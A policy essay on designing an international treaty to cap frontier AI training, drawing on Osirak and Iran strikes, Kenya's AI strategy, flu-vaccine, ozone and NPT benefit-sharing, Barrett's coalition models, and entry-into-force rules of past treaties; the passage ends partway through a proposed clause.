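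These cases fit a pattern that Braut-Hegghammer proposed in 2011 in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state with very little nuclear industry may give up after an attack because rebuilding costs too much, while a state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild and has a stronger reason to want a bomb. Three cases are too few to prove the pattern, and Iran's outcome is still open.

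### Bombing a data centre

If members used the last-resort clause in MIRI's draft to attack a data centre, they might be better able to keep the owner from resuming its work than Israel was after attacking Osirak. The owner would need thousands of new chips, which it could not make itself, and members could refuse to sell them. If they did not refuse, the owner might be training again within a year or two.

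However, a strike cannot reliably destroy what the project has already produced. Iran's uranium may have survived in tunnels, and model weights are far easier to save, since a developer can copy a terabyte to another country before a strike. Bombing makes most sense before a training run finishes, but that is when the evidence that it is dangerous is weakest. Software sabotage would kill fewer people. Israel and the United States reportedly wrote Stuxnet, a program that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, though neither has officially admitted it.

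The Iranian case also shows how an attack can discourage honesty. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. Israel began bombing on the morning of the planned visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Israel had planned its campaign long before, so the declaration did not cause it. But a government that has to give inspectors the address of every large data centre will wonder whether a potential attacker will also see the list.

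India and Pakistan, which had a similar fear, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of where those installations are. An AI agreement could protect declared and inspected data centres in the same way. Only the members acting together should be able to lift that protection, and only after inspectors have been refused entry or have found a forbidden run. Israel would have to accept these terms too. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak and called on it to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA. A state that uses force to uphold a rule but refuses to have its own compliance checked gives others an excuse to reject the rule.

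### Three ways to bring Israel in

Israel could join fully and accept inspections that protect its secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise "challenge inspection" may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. No government has requested such an inspection, so the rules are untested. They would also suit AI poorly, because inspectors would need to check the computers themselves. Inspectors would instead need tamper-proof records that show how much computing a machine has done but not what it computed. Engineers have proposed such records, but no rival states have relied on them.

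Israel could instead promise to follow the export rules without joining. It already does this with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 countries that restrict sales of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. In 1991, after a dispute with Washington over missile technology sent to South Africa, Israel agreed to follow the group's rules and later put them into its law. It has no vote in the group and receives no inspectors. The rules do not limit what a country builds for itself, so Israel kept its ballistic missiles. A similar promise on AI would help stop chips and model weights from leaking through Israel, but it would not restrict training there.

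The third possibility is for the United States to check Israel privately and vouch for it. This would be quick, and Israel's dependence on American chips gives Washington more leverage than Nixon chose to use. But the assurance would have to convince China as well as Israel's neighbours. China would reasonably worry that American companies could move forbidden research to Israel, and it might demand the right to vouch for a friendly state of its own.

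| Israel's role | Arab states | Türkiye | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member with protected inspections | Gulf states could accept the same terms for their data centres; Egypt would ask why Dimona stays closed | Could join on equal terms with a rival | Would lose a complaint about double standards, but would still want protection from attack |
| Follows export rules only | Egypt would probably claim the same exemption | As a full member of the missile group, would resent inspections that Israel avoids | Would gain no assurance about training inside Israel |
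| American assurance | Gulf partners might accept it quietly; Egypt would remember Dimona | Would be unlikely to rely on it, given its hostile relations with Israel | Would dismiss the word of a country that bombed it alongside Israel |

These reactions are guesses, but they all make full membership the best option for the region. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, complained in 2019 that other countries had nuclear missiles while his was told it could not have them, mentioning Israel. An AI exemption for Israel would give him the same grievance.

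Military sites are the hard part. Negotiators could give every member the same small allowance of uninspected military chips and use import records to check that nobody exceeded it. Whether this is safe depends on the training ceiling. Under the low ceiling in MIRI's draft, even a small closed site would be a serious gap. But a thousand H100-class chips would take about 40 years to match the largest training run of 2025. If the ceiling were set near the size of that run, Israel, Egypt and Türkiye could each keep a few rooms closed to inspectors.

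## Kenya: what states without frontier AI bring and ask

A limit on AI training would stop almost nothing that Kenya does today. In its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), the government says it wants local developers to concentrate on small models and on models that run on ordinary devices. Training a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 170 times less than the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. Kenya and most other governments could therefore sign without giving up much, but whether they would bother depends on what the agreement offers them.

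### Labellers, steam and a stalled data centre

Kenyans helped make today's chatbots usable. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Nairobi, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter to detect them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home $1.32 to $2. The workers have a strong claim to better pay and psychological care, but their work gives Kenya's government little leverage because companies can move it. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers in March 2024 and continued operating elsewhere.

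Kenya also has geothermal power, which supplies around 40 per cent of its energy mix, according to iAfrica's *Kenya's $1 Billion Microsoft-G42 Data Centre Project Stalls Over Power Supply Constraints*. During President William Ruto's state visit to Washington in May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 promised to build a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal complex north-west of Nairobi. The first phase was to use 100 megawatts and the finished site one gigawatt.

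The project has stalled, and reports give different reasons. Ruto said Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power it. NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment* relays a Bloomberg report that the companies wanted Kenya to guarantee annual payments for a fixed amount of computing capacity, but the government could not agree to the sum. iAfrica adds that the Treasury did not approve the technology ministry's proposal.

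The first phase probably stopped more because of money than electricity. Kenya's peak demand reached a record 2,444 megawatts in January, and its generating capacity is 3,000 to 3,200 megawatts, according to Thubron in *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center*. A full gigawatt would equal 41 per cent of that peak, which fits Ruto's remark fairly well, but the first 100 megawatts would add only 4 per cent.

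John Tanui, a senior official at the ministry, insisted that the project had "not failed or withdrawn", and the companies were considering a smaller version. Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) described the project in May as unlikely to go ahead. In September it was still Microsoft's most stalled African project, according to *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026).

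Smaller projects are doing better. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, is developing a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi. Amaco, a Greek company, has so far only proposed a $1.5 billion AI site in Mombasa that would generate its own electricity (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*).

One large data centre would make Kenya more important to an agreement. A 100-megawatt site could run about 67,000 H100-class chips, enough to match the largest training run of 2025 in about seven months. Africa hosts 0.6 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026), so most of its governments are far from hosting a site that large.

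### Kenya's diplomatic weight

In November 2024 Kenya helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that test AI models. It was the only African country among the ten founding members. Kenya had no such institute, and the strategy it published the following March listed a national AI risk and safety institute as something still to build. Kenya still took part in the network's work. In 2025 members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

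Nairobi hosts the headquarters of two UN bodies, the Environment Programme and UN-Habitat, and Kenya sat on the Security Council in 2021 and 2022. In September 2026 Ruto co-hosted a summit on multilateral cooperation with Canada's prime minister and the president of the European Council, according to KBC's *Ruto calls for technology driven growth in Africa at UN General Assembly*. Kenya also takes technology from both the United States and China. Huawei built Kenya's national data centre at Konza, south of Nairobi, and Microsoft was supposed to build another data centre at Olkaria.

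### What the government asks for

The 2025 strategy is mostly about catching up. The government wants Kenya to be Africa's leading hub for developing AI models. It plans three data centres capable of AI work within five years, and wants a factory that makes AI chips in the same period. The strategy also reports widespread worry about "data colonialism", in which foreign companies take Kenyans' data and keep the profits.

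The whole programme would cost 152 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. That is about $1.2 billion, less than half of what Mistral raised in a single round. One advanced chip factory usually costs more than $10 billion, so Kenya is very unlikely to build one by 2030. Members of a chip-based agreement would still have to tell Kenya either not to try or to accept inspectors if it did.

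Ruto's speeches are more about power. In New York in September he said Africa must build the technologies of this century and contribute to the rules that govern them, KBC reports. The next day he told the General Assembly that the equality of states "ends at the doors of the Security Council", according to allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026). He was complaining that Africa has 54 UN members but no permanent seat there, and he would presumably object to a two-country AI council on the same grounds.

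In the September call for control of frontier AI, Ruto and the other signatories asked more specifically for countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, according to the text published by the President of Finland. Kenya has not said publicly what it would want in return for accepting a ceiling on training.

### Why members might need Kenya's cooperation

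Banned work could move to any country without rules. A thousand H100-class chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft within about a month. They would draw only 1.5 megawatts, or 0.06 per cent of Kenya's peak demand, so Kenya could power them without cutting off other users. If members set the limit near the largest training run of 2025, a site that small would hardly matter. Kenya's practical importance therefore depends on how strict the limit is. Under a low limit, members need customs checks and a register of chips in nearly every country, and only the Kenyan government can let inspectors into a building in Mombasa.

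The other practical reason is votes. Important decisions in the UN General Assembly, including those on its budget, take two-thirds of the members that vote. If all 193 voted, 65 could block a decision, and Africa's 54 members would be 11 short of that. A majority in the Assembly can also adopt a treaty that was blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Geneva conference that had negotiated it, where every member had a veto. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

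General Assembly votes matter less if the agreement stays outside the UN, as the United States would probably prefer. Governments can write, fund and enforce a treaty without the Assembly, but they would need its support if they wanted a UN agency to do the inspecting.

These are good reasons to want Kenya as a party and to help it carry out the rules, but they don't show that it needs a vote on where to set the ceiling.

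### What Kenya would give up

The fairness argument is that states asked to forgo a technology should share in its benefits and in the decisions about it. One reply is that Kenya would lose very little. It has no frontier developer, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI fears, Kenyans gain from the limit as much as anyone.

But a ceiling would favor American and Chinese companies, which would keep the models they had already trained and could go on selling them, while a country that arrived later could never catch up. India has argued for some time that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capability, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Kenya would also depend on foreign companies for as long as the limit lasted. Those companies could raise prices, or a foreign government could order them to cut off access, as happened to users of two Anthropic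 models in June.

The fairness argument therefore supports a demand for secure access to AI more strongly than a claim to help set the ceiling, since Kenya has little to lose from a low one. Other poor countries have made similar bargains over vaccines, refrigerants and nuclear power, with quite different results.

### The flu samples Indonesia withheld

For decades, national laboratories had sent flu viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies used them to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's consent. In a pandemic, Indonesians would probably have been among the last to get that vaccine.

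The 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that the worry was reasonable. Rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance. WHO delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but many arrived after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation. A vaccine maker that wants virus samples must now sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate a tenth of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, reserve a tenth for WHO at an affordable price, or license its methods to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay half its running costs, about $28 million a year, and most of this goes to laboratories and surveillance in countries that need them.

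The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts bind the companies that sign them. That is a useful model for AI, where private firms own most of what poorer countries want. But the companies' promises have not yet been tested in a flu pandemic, when a government might stop doses from leaving its territory. They also cover only flu, so they did not help poor countries during Covid-19.

Indonesia won these terms because nobody else could supply its viruses. Withholding them was risky because it left Indonesia and other countries with less warning of a pandemic. Kenya could not win similar terms by withholding data labelling, because companies can hire labellers in another country. Kenya's closest equivalent to the virus samples is permission to inspect sites on its territory.

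### The fund that brought in China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Rich countries had used most of them. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year received ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join, because substitutes cost more and the protocol did not specify who would pay.

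In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as the difference in cost between a factory that uses CFCs and one that does not. Rich countries contribute according to a scale, and at a meeting in Nairobi they agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

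Developing countries and rich countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that spends the money. If a decision comes to a vote, it needs a majority in each group as well as two-thirds overall, so donors cannot impose their terms on recipients. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol. The fund was one reason, because China and India had made money their main condition for joining. Another was that parties restricted trade with countries outside the protocol.

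The grace period allowed China's CFC production to grow for much of the 1990s, before developing countries ended nearly all their CFC use in 2010. This delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually. A ten-year exemption from a training ceiling would be reckless, since one forbidden run might be enough to create a dangerous system. Extra time for paperwork would be safer. For example, Kenya could take three years to set up its chip register while the ceiling applied from the first day.

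Payment does not guarantee compliance either. The fund paid China to close its CFC factories, but in 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again. They later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. A hidden data centre would not show up in such measurements, so an AI fund should pay in stages, after inspections.

### What Article IV promised

Under Article IV of the NPT, parties have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy as long as they keep their promise not to build weapons. Parties that can help others must do so, with particular attention to developing countries. This was the main material reward for states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

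Developing countries complain that the reward has been small. The article specifies no sum, timetable or committee. The IAEA provides help with cancer treatment, pest control and power planning, among other things, but its technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary contributions. The fund's target was around €90 million a year in the early 2020s. The agency pays for most inspections from its regular budget, to which members must contribute, and poorer members have long objected to this difference.

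They also object to export controls. Most developing countries are not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 2008 exempted India from its usual inspection requirement. India has nuclear weapons and never signed the NPT, yet the exemption gave it access to nuclear trade that was supposed to be a reward for joining the treaty.

More than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, Africa has one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. This is mainly because reactors are expensive and many African grids are too small for a large one, not because of suppliers. Kenya has planned a nuclear plant for years and still has none. A legal right to a technology does little for a country that cannot pay for it, and the same would be true of a right to AI.

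### What the benefits would look like for AI

Members could start with computing capacity. If the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. That is about 370 for each of Africa's 54 countries, enough to be useful to universities and small companies. Because 20,000 chips would take only a day and a half to pass the compute ceiling in MIRI's draft, they should stay together in monitored data centres, where researchers could use them remotely. They would need about 30 megawatts, which Kenya could supply. The fund could also guarantee annual payments to whoever built the site. The Olkaria talks reportedly ended because there was no such guarantee.

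Member countries could get approved models through contracts like those for flu vaccines. A company that wanted to sell AI in those countries would choose what to provide from a list, with options such as free use for public hospitals and schools or a licence for a local firm to run the model. Kenya's strategy already names one use, a chatbot that gives pregnancy advice in local languages. Chinese open-weight models are free, so companies would have to offer something clearly better or easier to use. The contracts should also specify who can suspend access, because the benefit would be worth much less to Kenya if one government could do so alone.

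Inspection costs money too. If 100 countries each needed $2 million a year for customs training, chip registers and inspectors, the total would be $200 million, less than the roughly $320 million a year that the ozone fund now receives. Rich members should pay a fixed share of this, as they do for the ozone fund. Otherwise, the money would depend on voluntary contributions, as it does for the IAEA's technical help.

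A shared evaluation centre would probably be the cheapest benefit and the best suited to Kenya. It could test models in African languages for fraud, false medical advice and election disinformation. African governments would no longer have to rely on a foreign company's assurance that a model was safe, and developers would learn about failures their own testers miss.

### When help spreads the danger

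Any of these benefits could help somebody build what the agreement forbids, as Canada's reactor helped India build its 1974 nuclear device. Knowledge can also leak, as it did in the 1970s when the engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company and took home to Pakistan designs for uranium centrifuges.

Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear help leads to weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries with more civilian nuclear agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons because, although they make a bomb technically easier to build, they also make a secret effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are compatible. Help is safest when the supplier can see how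 the recipient uses it and can stop providing it.

AI is better suited to this than nuclear power, because a supplier can provide it over a network.

| Benefit | What could go wrong | A safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Users combine their shares for a forbidden training run | Remote use of monitored chips, with a cap on each project |
| Approved models | Someone copies the weights, and nobody can recall them | Access through the developer's servers, or weights only for models that members would let anyone publish |
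| Money for inspectors | Officials take the money and let chips through | Payment in stages, with checks against import records |
| Evaluation centre | Staff learn how to misuse models for weapons or cyberattacks | Keep tests for those dangers at a few secure sites |

Even under the safer forms of sharing, a Kenyan company that rents monitored chips still depends on whoever runs them, which is close to what the strategy calls data colonialism. Members could reduce this dependence by putting some of the monitored sites in Africa and hiring Africans to help run them. They cannot remove it entirely, because the sharing is safe only if the operators can cut users off.

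### Who speaks for Africa

Kenya cannot speak for the continent, as African governments have made clear. In February 2025 they chose the candidate of Djibouti, a country of about a million people, over Kenya's former prime minister Raila Odinga to chair the African Union Commission, the continent's most important diplomatic post.

African governments also disagree about AI institutions. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries to sign the September call at its launch, while ten African countries were founders of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kenya was the 16th African country to launch an AI strategy, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, a commentary from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. At that point, more than two-thirds of African countries had not yet published a national position that Kenya could represent.

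African countries do have ways of choosing a representative. In climate talks, they negotiate as a group of 54 with a rotating chair. A Kenyan held the position in 2024, and a Tanzanian took over. The method works less well for permanent positions. Kenya supports African governments' common position on the Security Council, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Warns UN Double Standards Are Eroding Trust in Global Order*. The governments agreed in 2005 to seek at least two permanent seats and five more temporary ones, but they have never settled which countries would get the permanent seats.

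If an AI agreement reserved places for Africa, the African Union should therefore fill them for fixed terms, and Kenya would have to compete for one. The most useful place for Kenya would be on the committee that manages the fund and access to computing, where recipients would hold half the seats, as under the Montreal Protocol. Kenya knows more than the donors about what its hospitals need and why its data centre stalled. On the ceiling, Kenya needs only to be notified and heard, as every affected state should be. This would matter most if a lower ceiling took away a model that Kenyans already use.

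## How many states must join before the rules bind

Negotiators have to decide how many states, and which ones, must ratify an AI agreement before its rules take effect. If they require too few, states outside the agreement can benefit from the members' restraint, but if they require too many, one government can delay all the others. Kenya, for example, would give up little by ratifying, but the agreement should probably not have to wait for it.

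### Four members out of twenty

The economist Scott Barrett has studied the first danger since *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if states join and comply out of self-interest, without a court or police force to make them. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) uses a model simple enough to solve by hand.

The model has *N* identical states. A state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. No state restrains itself alone, because *b* is less than *c*, but all would be better off if all did, because *c* is less than *N* times *b*. States first choose whether to join the agreement. The members then do what is best for them as a group, while outsiders, each acting in its own interest, never restrain themselves.

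If *k* members restrain themselves, each gets *kb* − *c*. They lose from restraint if *k* is below *c*/*b*, so the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*.

Suppose there are 20 states, and each one that restrains itself gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 but loses 3.5. With three members, each would be 0.5 worse off (3 − 3.5), so they would not restrain themselves. With four, each member gains 0.5. The other 16 states are free riders, which benefit without restraining themselves, and gain 4 each. The total gain for all 20 states is 66. If all 20 restrained themselves, each would gain 16.5, for a total of 330.

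A fifth member would leave, because it would gain 1.5 (5 − 3.5) by staying and 4 by leaving, since the other four would still find restraint worthwhile. If one of those four then left, the remaining three would give up restraint and the state that left would gain nothing. An agreement of four therefore meets what economists call the no-entry and no-exit conditions, which *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still uses to test whether an agreement is stable.

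The size of the coalition depends on the cost, in a rather discouraging way:

| Cost of restraint | Members | Total gain | Total gain if all 20 restrained themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 37 | 370 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |
| 10.5 | 11 | 104.5 | 190 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Every state joins only in the last row, where the agreement achieves almost nothing. When restraint requires little sacrifice, an agreement among a few states is enough to benefit its members, so the others can stay out and rely on those few to show restraint.

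Better inspections do not solve this problem, because the coalition stays small even though Barrett assumes that members keep all their promises. Threats do not work well either. The 20 states could agree to stop if one leaves, but a state considering leaving can work out that the other 19 would still gain 15.5 each by carrying on.

Barrett's model assumes identical states, which real states are not, and it has no penalties for outsiders, such as the trade restrictions that Barrett credits with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol. It still gives reason to question MIRI's optimism. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states once they understand the risks, with benefits and sanctions for the reluctant. In Barrett's model, every state understands the situation perfectly and most stay out, so the coalition would have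 to rely mainly on the benefits and sanctions to get them to join.

### When one defector is enough

Now suppose that any one of *n* capable states can cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Restraint is then worthwhile only if all *n* states practice it. Each state loses 20 in a catastrophe and, as before, 3.5 by restraining itself. A state that broke ranks while the others held back would save 3.5 and lose 20. Free riding no longer benefits a state, because it destroys the safety the state hoped to enjoy without restraining itself.

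Barrett (2013) reached a similar result for global warming in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If governments knew the exact threshold for catastrophe, and catastrophe was far worse than the cost of avoiding it, a treaty would only have to coordinate them.

Mistrust can still prevent agreement. If a state expects even one other to cheat, restraint would lose it 3.5 without preventing the catastrophe, so it would do better not to hold back. With these numbers, it should restrain itself only if it sees more than a 17.5 per cent chance (3.5 ÷ 20) that all the others will. That condition is easy to meet when there is only one other capable state. With five capable states, and the same independent chance for each, it would have to think each of the others at least 65 per cent likely to comply. With 20, the figure is 91 per cent. Inspections therefore matter much more here than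 in the first model, since they give governments a reason to believe each other.

Barrett discusses an experiment on this kind of problem. Ten groups of six people played a game in which each player received €40 and could pay up to €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds, without talking to the others. If the pot reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest. Only five groups reached €120.

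He blames the silence and shows how a treaty could have helped. If all six players promise €20, each keeps €20. If one then walks out, the other five can cut their payments to €16.80 each, which leaves the sixth to pay €36 and keep only €4 instead of €20. The AI case is harsher because no other state can make up for one that trains a dangerous system.

It also matters which states *n* includes. For smallpox eradication, it included every country, because the virus could have survived in any of them. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* describes how eradication depended on the weakest link. For superintelligence, *n* includes only states that could train the system or host the chips for it. It excludes Kenya today because Kenya cannot cause the catastrophe, even though Kenyans would suffer from it as much as anyone.

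The number of states that must join depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. Dozens of states might be capable of building one if a training run the size of MIRI's compute ceiling were enough, but few would be if it took as much as the largest training run of 2025. The number of capable states grows as algorithms improve, so an agreement that includes every capable state when it takes effect may not include them all three years later.

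### Two reasons to doubt the comforting version

States may not agree that there is a catastrophe to avoid. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states deciding whether to stop racing. In this model, even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning can be better off joining an agreement, depending on how much it values winning and how dangerous it thinks the race is.

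Small changes in the leading state's estimate of the risk of catastrophe can decide whether it joins. In an invented example, the agreement is worth 1 to the leader, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe nothing, and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. If it sees a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.96 (0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5) and it joins. If it sees a 10 per cent risk, racing is worth 1.08 and it stays out. A president who thinks AI is "almost completely good" would presumably put the risk lower still. The trailing state could offer concessions to make up the difference, though the leader might then exaggerate its confidence to get more.

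States also don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, and Barrett finds that coordination normally collapses under such uncertainty. Each step towards the threshold then raises the risk only a little, and the state that takes it keeps the gain while all states share the risk, so the free-rider problem returns. Experiments summarised in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that groups act together only once the uncertainty falls to somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold.

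Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of AI training would be particularly dangerous, and their proposed ceiling is 1/500 the size of the largest run of 2025. An agreement can set a limit well below the likely danger, which at least makes a breach easy to recognise. But governments would still be tempted to argue, perhaps correctly, that a run slightly above the limit was safe.

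### Matching the models to the risks

| Risk | What one outsider can do | Closest model | Who must join at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, hacking and faulty products from ordinary AI | Leave some of the harm in place | Free riding | Enough states to make restraint worthwhile |
| Published weights of a model that helps make biological weapons | Undo everyone else's caution with one release | One defector suffices | Every state whose developers could train such a model |
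| Superintelligence | Possibly cause the catastrophe alone | One defector suffices, if states agree on the danger | Every state that could train or host it |
| AI in weapons and military decisions | Gain an advantage over a rival | A contest between rivals | The rivals themselves |

Membership is the smaller problem in the contest between rivals. Barrett shows that two states in his model can always sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future, because each can punish the other for breaking the agreement by breaking it too. A third military power, such as Russia, makes cooperation harder to sustain.

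A single entry rule for all four risks would be wrong for most of them. Either the rules on fraud would take effect too late, or the rules on superintelligence would take effect while a capable state was still outside the agreement.

### What earlier treaties required

| Agreement | Ratifications required | Time from opening to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 2 months |
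| NPT, 1968 | The same three states and 40 others | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states or regional bodies with at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

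The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required ratification by the governments that had led the drafting and wanted the treaty, plus any 40 other states. This meant no other state could block it, but the drawback was that it took effect without France, China, West Germany or Japan.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once states accounting for at least two-thirds of global consumption of the substances it controlled had joined. A small consumer could not block it by staying out, but any state or group of states with more than a third of consumption could have. This risk was probably small because the main consumers already wanted the rules. Barrett argues that the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if it had to act alone.

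The Kyoto Protocol's threshold was also based on shares of emissions, which helped a holdout, a state that delays joining to get better terms. The United States produced about 36 per cent of the relevant emissions, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. After that, it could not take effect without Russia, which produced 17 per cent. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November. Kyoto's supporters could accept Russia's terms, but they had waited three years to learn them.

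### The test ban that is still waiting

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. During the talks in Geneva, Britain, Russia and China insisted that it also bind India, Pakistan and Israel, which were outside the NPT. To avoid singling out those three, the negotiators listed 44 states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, and required all of them to ratify before the treaty could take effect.

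India objected that the nuclear powers had promised no timetable for disarmament, and that the clause pressured it to join a treaty it had rejected. The talks ended without consensus in August 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026), and supporters kept the list in the text they took to the UN General Assembly. The treaty therefore opened for signature on 24 September with a condition India had already refused to meet.

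Bill Clinton signed that day, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, when it got 48 of the 67 votes it needed. So far 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, most recently Tonga, but only 35 of the 44 have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The obstacles in the table are partly inferred from governments' statements over the years.

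| Missing state | Status in November 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | Senate opposition; the Trump administration has threatened to test |
| China | Signed, not ratified | Probably waiting for the United States |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | Wants the same status as the United States |
| India | Not signed | Rejects the treaty as unequal |
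| Pakistan | Not signed | Unlikely to move before India |
| North Korea | Not signed | Has tested six weapons since 2006 |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | Fears that rivals would abuse inspections |
| Egypt | Signed, not ratified | Objects to Israel's position outside the NPT |
| Iran | Signed, not ratified | Says nuclear-armed states should go first |

Under a rule like this, no state gains much by ratifying early, because the treaty doesn't take effect until the last required state ratifies. If Egypt ratified tomorrow, eight other required states would still not have done so. For the same reason, a state loses little by revoking its ratification. Russia revoked its own in November 2023 but kept its signature and went on running its monitoring stations.

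Daryl Kimball, who heads a disarmament group in Washington, said in September that progress with the holdouts had "ground to a halt", according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The United States accuses Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, which both deny. In October 2025 Trump said he intended to resume American testing for the first time since 1992. Kimball thinks the White House is still considering this, although it took no active steps in 2026. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that a Russian envoy has since called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

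The treaty has been of some use. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards, though the nuclear powers' voluntary moratoriums explain part of the drop. A preparatory commission in Vienna has built over 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Robert Floyd, who runs the commission, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November that Russia hosts 32 of these facilities and sends their data to Vienna.

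On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Floyd was speaking from Namibia, where about 250 experts were practising an inspection that they do not yet have the power to carry out. The monitoring network may miss very small explosions, and inspectors cannot visit the test sites to settle the American accusations. Kimball wants the five nuclear powers to adopt voluntary checks in the meantime. A former head of the US nuclear weapons agency has suggested that they take radiation detectors to each other's experiments.

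A looser entry rule would have solved only part of the problem. If any 40 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would probably have taken effect by 2000, and inspectors could now visit 179 countries, though not the United States or China. Russia would have been bound from the start, and would have had to withdraw from a working treaty instead of cancelling a ratification that had no effect.

Barrett's model suggests that the ratifying states should by now have dropped the clause and gone ahead by themselves. They probably haven't because a ban without the largest nuclear powers would add little to what they already have.

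### A first clause for AI, and what is wrong with it

An AI agreement could combine the Montreal Protocol's shares with a short list of names. It might take effect when all of these are true:

1. The United States and China have ratified.
2. The states that have ratified host at least 85 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to a table fixed on the day the agreement opens for signature.
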